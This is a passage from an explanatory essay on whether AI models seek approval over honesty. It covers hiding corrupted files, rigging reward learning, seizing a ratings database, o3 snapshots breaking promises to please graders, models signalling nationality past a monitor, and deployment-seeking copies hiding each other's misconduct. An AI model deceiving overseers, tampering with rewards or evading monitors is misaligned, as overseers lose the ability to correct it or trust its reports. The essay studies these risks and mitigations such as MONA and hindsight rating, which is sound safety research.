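The rigged question is worse than guessing, because it takes up the manager's time and the assistant learns nothing from the answer. An approval-maximiser might well prefer to ask it, since the manager would be glad to hear that the job will finish on time. When the assistant asks the honest question, it also discloses the fault, because the manager can't choose between the options without knowing about the 40 files.

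Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, proves a general version of this point. If a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which person ends up behaving in which way, an observer can learn nothing from their behaviour about what they want. The same is true if the observer merely can't rule out such manipulation.

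### An agent that models its evaluator

*Not Deceiving the Evaluator* sketches an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its evaluator's utility function. The agent assumes that the evaluator starts with some beliefs about the world, updates them correctly on new observations, and gives rewards according to the state they think the world is in. It doesn't know the evaluator's utility function or initial beliefs, so it considers every computable possibility. It judges plans by the utility of the states they would actually lead to, not by the rewards they would bring. The essay conjectures, without proof, that such an agent won't try to deceive its evaluator, because a better-informed evaluator gives rewards that reveal more about the utility function.

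One reader asked how deception could arise in this design, since the evaluator sees everything the agent sees. The answer in the discussion was that an evaluator can start with mistaken beliefs. The following example from that discussion is adapted to the server move. A careful copy succeeds half the time, which is worth 10, and otherwise fails visibly, which is worth 0. A "fast" setting always produces a complete folder list, but the files are corrupted, which is worth −1. The manager is 8/9 sure that the fast setting has no effect on the careful copy.

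If the assistant uses the fast setting, the manager sees a complete list, puts the chance of intact files at 4/5, and so rates the job at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8. A careful copy gets an average rating of 5. An approval-maximiser therefore uses the fast setting, but the essay's agent makes the careful copy, because the fast copy's true value is −1 and the careful copy's is 5.

This agent neither exploits nor corrects the manager's mistake. If it already knows what the manager values, it has nothing to learn by explaining the fast setting. It can therefore avoid deceiving the manager and still fall short of honesty, which also requires disclosure.

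The manager might also have a reason to mislead the assistant. The assistant acts on its own beliefs about the facts, so a manager who trusts the fast setting could try to get the assistant to choose it by giving ratings that misstate what they value. A reply in the discussion accepted this, but advised evaluators to report honestly and not assume they know something the AI doesn't.

Such agents are hard to build. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games remove the incentives for deception that RLHF creates, but say that researchers have explored them only in simple settings. In larger ones, the assistant must solve very hard planning problems under uncertainty and predict people accurately. In their study with human participants, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people took in a building task, and people rated it nearly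 as helpful as an expert human. That is good evidence that the method can produce a useful assistant, but honesty depends on what the assistant knows, how it learns and what its user can do, and each of these can undermine the argument that it will be honest.

### Learning that the agent can rig

The example of the two questions assumes that the assistant accounts for its own influence on the answers. It knows that anyone would say yes to the rigged question, so it learns nothing when the manager does. An assistant that took answers at face value would conclude that the manager wanted to skip the files.

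Suppose restoring the files is difficult, so it is worth only 7 even to a manager who wants it. An honest question is then worth (7 + 10)/2 − 1 = 7.5 on average. The naive assistant values the rigged question at 9, because that question always leads to the easier goal. The assistant therefore has a reason to manipulate the manager's answer, even though its goal is to do what the manager wants.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines a learning process as riggable if the agent can push it towards a reward function that the agent prefers. In an unriggable process, the agent learns the same reward function on average, whatever policy it follows. For example, an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password has a reason to rig the process by giving the user the password, because it indirectly gets a reward when the user enters it correctly.

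An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter standard. The agent learns about facts that its actions can't change, much as a Bayesian reasoner would, so it can't manipulate the process at all.

The difference is easier to see if the assistant can ask either the manager or a deputy and adopts whatever goal that person states. Suppose the two always disagree about damaged files.

- If the deputy always wants to skip them, the assistant can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.
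- If a hidden coin toss decides which of the two wants to skip them, each person is equally likely to give either answer. The process is unriggable, but the assistant's choice still affects what it learns, because the other person would have said the opposite.
- If the assistant treats both people's answers as evidence of what the company needs, and correctly allows for how each of them tends to answer, the process is uninfluenceable.

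The second case is fragile. If the assistant overheard the deputy's opinion, it could use it to choose whom to ask, and the process would be riggable again.

Treating approval as evidence therefore protects users only if the agent also accounts for how its own behaviour produced that approval. Standard RLHF doesn't do this, as the earlier example of hidden installation errors showed.

### Is the goal the work or the thumbs-up?

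An agent that reasons correctly about its influence might still be wrong about what the evidence refers to. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations such as rewards, and finds that it can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". A large reward may mean that the world is in a good state, but the agent may conclude that people were satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can rule this out.

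Suppose an assistant has received a thumbs-up after every successful job. Its whole history fits both the hypothesis that its goal is intact files and the hypothesis that its goal is thumbs-ups in the database. If it does a bad job and changes the rating to a thumbs-up, the first hypothesis predicts a low reward and the second predicts a high one. The assistant then reads a high reward, because its rewards come from the database.

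Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In outline, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
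4. Both hypotheses imply that an experiment to tell them apart would cost little.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical argument that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four give the agent a reason to test the signal and then to control it. The last two imply that people couldn't stop it. Cohen concludes that such an agent would cause everyone to die if it planned over the long term.

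The agent can have reason to take control of its ratings even if it thinks the second hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the assistant does all its normal work and also takes control of the ratings database. If its goal is intact files, this wastes 0.05 units of value per job. If its goal is thumbs-ups, it turns the one thumbs-down in every ten jobs into a thumbs-up, which adds 1 unit per job on average. Taking control is therefore worthwhile if the second hypothesis has a probability above 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. If the waste were 0.5 units, the probability would have to be above a third.

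Several people objected to the argument in exchanges collected in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*. A commenter called cfoster0 compared the agent to a monk who understands how rewarding narcotics would feel but doesn't want them, since working out where reward comes from is different from wanting it. Cohen replies in his essay that an agent often has to learn what counts as success as it goes. For example, an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games must treat reward as evidence of success, find out what produces it and then pursue that. David Johnston answered that a good player still wants only the score they would have got without cheating.

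The monk is a good counterexample for agents whose goals are already settled. But an agent that learns its goal from approval can still be persuaded about what that goal is, so Cohen's argument applies to it more directly than to the monk. Johnston's reply is more useful here, because "what the manager would have said without interference" is also a goal that fits the assistant's whole history. The agent would need to strongly favour this kind of interpretation from the start, contrary to the third assumption.

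Cohen accepts that some agents would have such a bias. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, "win at chess" is a far simpler account of its reward than one involving a computer's memory cell. He doubts this would hold for agents working in the wider world, and thinks an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses out of hand would be less competent. But the assistant in the example above could consider the second hypothesis, give it a probability of 1%, and still leave the database alone. Much therefore depends on how little the agent must give up to take control. Cohen agrees that short-sightedness weakens the fourth assumption, because an experiment uses up a larger share of the time that a short-sighted agent cares about.

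*Not Deceiving the Evaluator* leaves open whether an agent that treats approval as evidence is honest. Its agent assumes that rewards reflect an evaluator's beliefs and wishes, so it cannot represent a rating that it wrote itself. It also considers every computable utility function, including some that value high ratings for their own sake.

### When the agent has learned enough

The assistant also has less reason to ask as it learns what the manager wants. If it is 95% sure that the manager wants the files restored, restoring them without asking is worth 9.5, while an honest question is still worth 9. It stops asking once it is more than 90% sure. It then restores the files and says nothing about the damage, because a report would take up the manager's time for little benefit. In one case out of 20, the manager gets a day's delay that they would have refused.

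Rohin Shah raised a more serious version of this problem in a comment on Ward's proposal, which concerns several people who each have their own AI agent. In Ward's example, two people want different proportions of two types of vaccine. Each person's agent learns what its user wants by watching people's choices. One agent can poison the other agent's user so that they give no feedback, which changes what that user's agent learns and therefore which vaccines it makes.

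Ward's remedy is a "shared value prior", an assumption that everybody's preferences are similar. The agent can then learn about its own user from the other person's choices, so it would rather observe them than interfere. Shah called this a temporary solution at best, because once the agent has learned all it can about the reward, it no longer needs the other person's choices and starts manipulating them. Shah was also wary of giving an agent an assumption that may be false.

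Ward had listed both problems, among other drawbacks. Manipulation can be informative, since a person's response to a threat reveals something about their preferences. An agent might also interrogate people to extract as much information as possible. In reply to Shah, Ward suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time or between contexts.

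This could work for the server move. Suppose the manager's preference has a 20% chance of reversing between jobs. An assistant that was 95% sure after the last job is only 77% sure at the next one, since 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. Acting on its best guess is now worth 7.7, so it asks again. But the assumption has to be roughly true, because if the manager's wishes never changed, the assistant would waste their time with questions.

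Losing the incentive to learn has different consequences in the two settings. An assistant that is sure of its user's wishes still aims to satisfy them, so its silence does harm mainly when it is wrong about those wishes. Ward's agent doesn't aim to satisfy the other person, so once it no longer needs their feedback, nothing in its goal protects them from manipulation.

### Hiding things for the user's benefit

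Even an assistant that fully shares its user's goal may sometimes limit what the user sees. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effects but given the user more information. They find three reasons a helpful assistant might choose the less informative action.

Emmons and colleagues begin with a case in which an assistant has no reason to hide its errors. The assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine that keeps no log, and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore reveals its errors,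 whereas Lang and colleagues' approval-trained agent hid them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the user observes.

An assistant with private information may need to hide options from the user in order to help them. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If the assistant can't send messages, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A user who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can tell the user which versions work, it doesn't need to hide any, though the proof assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that the user understands them.

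The second reason is to learn what the user wants. For example, a user is choosing between two computers in a cluster and cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors (GPUs), but both are built for ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look like a GPU machine, sees which the user picks, and uses that information when it later has to choose on their behalf. This can be the assistant's best option even if it can send the user messages. It is unnecessary when they can communicate freely in both directions, because the user can then state a preference.

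The third reason is that people make mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a manual that gives the exact values or a summary that says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when more is at stake. In their formula, the user picks the better setting with probability e^d/(1 + e^d), where d is how much more it is worth than the other.

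| What the user reads | Value of the better setting, as the user sees it | Chance of choosing it | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better because the user takes more care when the difference is really only 1. The researchers note that they haven't tested whether people behave like this. In their simulation of a user choosing among five products, an assistant did best when the user chose almost at random by hiding as many products as it could, which amounted to making the choice for the user.

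Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs on average. That defence is convincing for the list of versions and the summary, which don't mislead even a user who takes them at face value. It is weaker for the fake GPU machine. A user who knows that the display is sometimes false can allow for it, but one who doesn't know this will believe they have chosen a GPU machine when none was available. The assistant means well, but its report moves that user's beliefs further from the truth, so the report is dishonest by the effect-based definition.

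Users would also find it hard to tell a helpful omission from a self-serving one, because an agent that maximises approval could produce the same short list to hide a version it had failed to install. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users about any interference and let them override it.

A commenter on *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* doubted that people could agree, even informally, on what counts as deceiving a less capable evaluator, and asked how anyone could then say that a design avoids it. A reply correctly pointed out that the design doesn't use the concept, so a bad definition could make an argument about the agent unsound but wouldn't change how the agent behaves. But the essay's case for the design is such an argument. Nobody can prove or refute its conjecture without first deciding whether, for example, leaving the manager mistaken about the fast setting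 counts as deception.

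## Do trained language models seek approval?

Developers train a language model by rewarding some of its outputs, not by writing a goal into it, and they find out afterwards how this has shaped its behaviour. The incentives described so far predict that behaviour only to the extent that training has made the model pursue approval, or act much as if it did.

### What reward does to a model

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a trained agent but does not usually become its goal. Suppose the assistant compares checksums, finds a corrupted file, repairs it and gets a thumbs-up. Training strengthens the processes in the model that led to the thumbs-up. If the model was working out which files were damaged, it becomes more inclined to look for damaged files. Training doesn't strengthen any thought about getting a thumbs-up, because the model had no such thought while it was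 working.

On this view, an assistant that had come to care about intact files would not want to take over the ratings database, because it could foresee that giving itself thumbs-ups would train it to do that more and repair files less.

Turner also rejects the argument that an agent must want reward because training selected it for earning reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that learned to run to the right because its developers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level.

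Others think reward becomes the goal more often. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about Turner's argument, cites the writer gwern's reply that this happens with a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A simpler reply is that when a grader makes mistakes, training can favour a model that works out what the grader wants, because it will score higher than one that just does the task.

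*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to study when we should expect trained models to seek approval. It notes that a trained model could in principle memorise a good action for every situation without any concept of reward.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in one of every 100 attempts at a task, and only about the task in the other 99. Because the grader is sometimes wrong, the attempts that consider the grader score slightly higher on average, and each round of training raises their odds by 5%. After 100 rounds, they make up 57% of attempts. Their share would stay at 1% if the grader were always right, or at zero if the model had never reasoned about graders.

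Turner's original argument fits agents that learn from scratch. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model whose main goal is reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believe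 about their graders.

The researchers trained models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for each belief, rather than stating the grader's wishes in a prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or suspect a test. When a prompt described a grader whose wishes conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote the code the user would want. The invented documents described what the grader rewarded but never how a model had responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

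A model that learns that its grader likes double quotation marks in code might use them because it assumes that users like them too, rather than to please the grader. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy used double marks in, say, 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 30 percentage points. Other versions of the experiment replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

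To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Whatever the reason, changes between versions of one model are better evidence than the size of any single gap.

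They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest snapshots, regardless of which other authority the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

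### Honest when the grader rewards honesty

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

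| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early snapshot and by about 68 in the late one. When both believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late snapshot was more honest than the early one, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Further training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, which could help or harm the people it dealt with. Results were similar in a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

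Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. Højmark's team measured how often each model used a particular one-line way of building a list. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original GPT-OSS-120B and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so at least GPT-OSS-120B had probably learned something broader than a particular trick.

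Models sometimes reveal this kind of reasoning. A late o3 snapshot was asked for a random odd number. It noticed stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two snapshots wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where it wrote nothing about grading. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

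### What the measurements leave open

The o3 results concern an automated grader of code, and following the grader often meant going against users. They show that a model can learn to follow whatever produces its score, as an approval-maximiser does, but not that training on thumbs-ups makes a model seek thumbs-ups. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the method could also measure sycophancy, but that they had done little to explore such uses.

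None of the o3 snapshots had been through safety training, so the results may not apply to the model that OpenAI released. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend, in which capabilities training made a model follow hints about reward over direct instructions. The paper also reports that reasoning about reward increased when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though it does not investigate this in depth. Safety training may therefore not fix the problem permanently.

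Højmark and colleagues point out that their evidence of a rise comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The models didn't always recall the invented facts in more complicated settings, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it has forgotten the facts. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

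The study also measures something weaker than the behaviour Turner doubts, which is giving up the task for the sake of the reward. A model that uses the grader's favourite quotation marks still does the task and doesn't tamper with the scoring program. The study didn't give its models a choice between the task and the reward.

### Three things a model might want

Even a model that seeks reward could have any of several goals. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that pursues whatever leads training to preserve its behaviour or developers to deploy it. Mallen argues that such goals are plausible because they are simple and work in every training task.

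The most familiar kind seeks reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. If the assistant gets one rating for the whole server move, it reports the 40 files only if that raises the rating. If developers later ask whether it hid anything and score the answer separately, the answer belongs to a new episode. The model then has no reason to protect its earlier work, so it confesses if that earns a good score.

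A second kind wants reinforcement for the action it is taking now. In basic reinforcement learning, the training signal for an action at time t is the return,

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so this kind normally behaves exactly like the first.

Developers can distinguish a model that wants reward on the episode from one that wants reinforcement for its present action by scoring each action on its own merits. Suppose that checking the files scores 2 for that step but reveals damage that lowers the score of the later reporting step by 3. The first model skips the check, because it would reduce the total by 1. The second makes the check, as long as the later loss doesn't count against that step. Mallen thinks the second model might also be less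 likely to seize power, because doing so in a single action would be nearly impossible, although the model could still collude with itself across actions.

The third kind seeks to be chosen by developers for deployment and will give up reward to stay in use. Suppose disclosing the 40 files would earn a thumbs-up for candour but lead the company to switch to another assistant. This kind of model hides the files, whereas a model that seeks reward on the episode discloses them. The difference also matters when one copy of a model monitors another. A copy that seeks only its own reward reports the other's misconduct if reports score well, but one that seeks deployment might keep quiet because a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies.

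### Honest tests

To look for such motives, developers could use what Mallen calls honest tests, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model probably understands that doing so could stop developers from deploying it.

A model that optimises only for reward on the current episode should take the offer anyway. A model that aims to be deployed should refuse, but so should one that aims to serve its users, so the test can't tell these two apart.

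Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is well-intentioned, a 20% chance that it wants reward on the episode and a 20% chance that it wants to be deployed. The test catches 90% of models that want reward on the episode and none of the others. If the model passes, the chance that it wants reward on the episode falls to about 2%, but the chance that it wants to be deployed rises to about 24%.

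The test also depends on whether the model trusts the offer. The model may suspect that developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and train it to stop. Suppose it would get 10 units of reward from a genuine offer, nothing from a fake one and 5 for behaving normally. It would then take the offer only if it thought the offer was more likely to be genuine than fake. Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train models to believe them, but warns that both approaches might fail.

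Training models to pass the test could make matters worse. A reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve the offer, or training might favour models that want deployment and so have a reason to behave well whenever someone could remove them. Mallen expects commercial pressure to push developers towards such training, because they can't comfortably sell a model that keeps failing. They would do better to keep some sources of evidence out of training, such as careful human checks for cheating.

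Real models probably have mixed motives. Mallen notes that a reward-seeker with some good intentions might behave better once it believed training was over, while one with some desire for long-term power might behave worse. It's also unclear what a pure reward-seeker would do if nobody was recording a reward. It might go on acting as if it were in training.

### The case from everyday use

Sceptics accept that models sometimes pursue scores, but argue that unconditional reward-seeking poorly explains their behaviour in ordinary use. A model that treated every request as a graded test would keep guessing at the scoring rule and looking for an answer key. It would be almost useless for discussing program design, where there is no answer key. Yet people use models for such work every day, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model it tested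 with the same tools. Zhang also found few severe misrepresentations in real coding sessions.

One explanation is that models pursue reward mainly when a task looks like the graded exercises they trained on. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. Another explanation is that much of the bad behaviour is habit. Suppose a user tells the assistant that they mark down summaries that overclaim. An assistant pursuing that user's approval would become more careful, while one acting from habit might agree politely and then overclaim again. The Meta chatbot's farewells fit the habit explanation.

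The sceptics have a good case against the idea that models seek reward regardless of context, but their evidence is weaker against reward-seeking that depends on context. In a short conversation with an attentive user, helping is often the best way to earn approval, so a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned assistant would behave alike. They would differ mainly when the user couldn't check the work, as with the failed restaurant bookings, and in those cases the user's impression of good service is weak evidence of how the model behaved. Everyday tasks also tend to be shorter and more closely supervised than the tests where models cheat, so grading might not be why models behave differently in the two settings.

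Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task with and without signs of grading, while holding the task's length and the amount of supervision constant. To measure approval-seeking directly, they could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to released models in ordinary conversations. They would teach one copy of a model that users give high ratings to a kind of answer that serves them badly, and teach another copy that users give such answers low ratings. If the first copy gave those answers much more often than the second, this would show that the model was following ratings at users' expense.

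Turner has proposed a stricter standard. When a model could either get higher reward or finish the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, after ordinary training that didn't include instructions to maximise reward.

To find out why a model wanted approval, which none of these tests would reveal, researchers could change its beliefs about whether graders can affect its future. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep pleasing a grader even when it believes the grader can't affect its future, whereas one that pleases graders to stay in use should stop.

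## Can approval be given so that honesty pays?

Nobody can yet say with much confidence what goals a trained model has, but developers can change what they approve of and when. In the fix-disclose-or-hide model, the assistant hid the 40 corrupted files when that left it better off than repairing them or reporting them honestly. Most of the proposals below change how well one of these options turns out for the assistant, for instance by making discovery more likely or by rewarding admissions. Approving each step in advance instead limits how far ahead the assistant has reason to plan.

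### Approving each step in advance

Christiano's approval-directed agent would reject a plan to deceive its overseer, because the overseer would disapprove of the plan now. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes argues that people sometimes work like this. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually admires a person who values honesty. The admirer would love that person's praise, but the thought of tricking them into giving it is repellent, because the admirer imagines what that person would think of the trick.

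The comparison suggests that a capable mind can work this way, but a commenter on the essay asked what would correct an AI's learned model of its overseer if it drifted from what is good. The overseer's knowledge also limits this approach. For example, a manager who has never heard of checksums has no opinion on a plan to compare them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the return, which includes later rewards. MONA trains the action at step i only on

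r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight.

Suppose the assistant writes a checklist for the server move, and the manager later uses it to score the work.

| Checklist | Approval of the checklist | Score of the work against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
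| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial checklist because it has the higher total. MONA trains the first step only on approval of the checklist, so it favours the thorough one. This works as long as the trivial checklist looks slightly worse to the manager, even if the manager doesn't realise it is part of a scheme.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

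MONA was tested in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In a programming task much like the checklist example, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the other language task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same income and expenses more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one,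 and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

In the last setting, a simple grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

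These are good demonstrations that the method can remove a motive for multi-step schemes even if no one detects the schemes. But the researchers designed the settings to contain such schemes, and the language tasks had only two steps each.

### What foresight can't fix

MONA does not prevent misleading statements within a single step. If "all files moved successfully" earns more approval than a report of the damage, the assistant still says it. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a problem their method cannot solve. In the programming task, a model could also write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long code.

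In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, why the agent would have written thorough tests if the overseer had scored trivial and thorough ones equally. Lindner answered that nothing would have pushed the agent towards trivial tests, and that the language model acting as overseer probably favoured thorough ones slightly, as a person would. The method therefore needs an overseer that rates preparations for a scheme at least a little lower than honest work.

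Filan also raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection that the overseer now has to foresee the consequences of each action. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines how the rest will go. If the overseer wrongly imagines a good book, the overseer rewards the opening of a bad one. In the server move, a manager might have to decide whether deleting the old copies is wise before anyone has tried to use the new ones, whereas in ordinary training the manager could wait to see the result.

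One reply is that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects anyway, because developers can't wait years before scoring it. Another is that people are less likely to reward a disaster by mistake when they judge single actions. For example, a manager who misjudges a file-copying tool would still refuse a proposal to take over the ratings database. Farquhar and colleagues add that judging a plan is easier than making one.

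The reply is convincing for actions that look alarming, but an overseer who can't see the point of a brilliant move still won't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and advise against using MONA on today's systems, where they think developers can still catch most cheating by monitoring. They see it as a method for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

An overseer might try to improve their foresight by letting the plan run and looking at the result, but this can bring the schemes back. In a variant of the loan task, approval of each summary depended on how well a separate, fixed copy of the model decided using that summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the fixed copy responded to tone.

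### Waiting for the outcome

The opposite approach is to give approval after the outcome. Suppose the assistant loses 10 units of approval if the manager discovers a cover-up, gains 10 if the cover-up goes unnoticed, and gains 5 if it repairs the damage. If the manager rates the move at once and has a 10% chance of discovering the damage, hiding it yields 8 on average. If the manager waits a month and has a 60% chance of opening a damaged file in that time, hiding it yields −2 on average, so the assistant makes the repair.

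Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad advice so that they can rate it would be unethical. *RLHS* proposes simulating the outcome instead. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator then rates the chatbot. The simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. The simulator's prompt leaves out the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot can't gain by making the future sound better than it is.

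How long the simulation must run depends on how late harm can appear. If rewards range over r̄ − r̲ and each step has γ times the weight of the one before, stopping after N steps can miss up to

γ^(N+1)(r̄ − r̲)/(1 − γ)

of the difference between two outcomes. With γ at 0.9 and a range of 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50.

The main tests used a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see the products' features and the shopper could not. True utility was 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked a feature the shopper needed. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Another language model played the shopper and supplied all the ratings used in training. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With ratings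 given after the outcome, its average rating was 0.41 and its true utility was 0.18. Even when the small chatbot model did its own simulating, true utility reached 0.12.

Two hundred people then shopped with versions of Llama-3-8B trained in these two ways. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
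|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for anyone who relies on thumbs-ups. The two chatbots looked equally good at the end of the conversation, so a company comparing immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

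Users judging in hindsight can only take into account what they get to see. In the study, people who didn't buy anything received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would not have lost approval for it. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues avoided detection in the same way. *RLHS* also included a version of the training in which the evaluator saw everything, but real users rarely do.

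Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight rewards whatever produces a good-looking outcome, including schemes nobody understands. The objection is weaker for shopping advice, because the chatbot doesn't control the product or the simulator, but much stronger for the server move, where the assistant could replace damaged files with convincing fakes before the manager looked. Hindsight therefore suits advice whose results the adviser can't alter, while approval in advance is safer for long tasks in which the agent controls the evidence. The two are hard to combine, because an overseer who waits for the result gives up MONA's protection.

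### Paying for confessions

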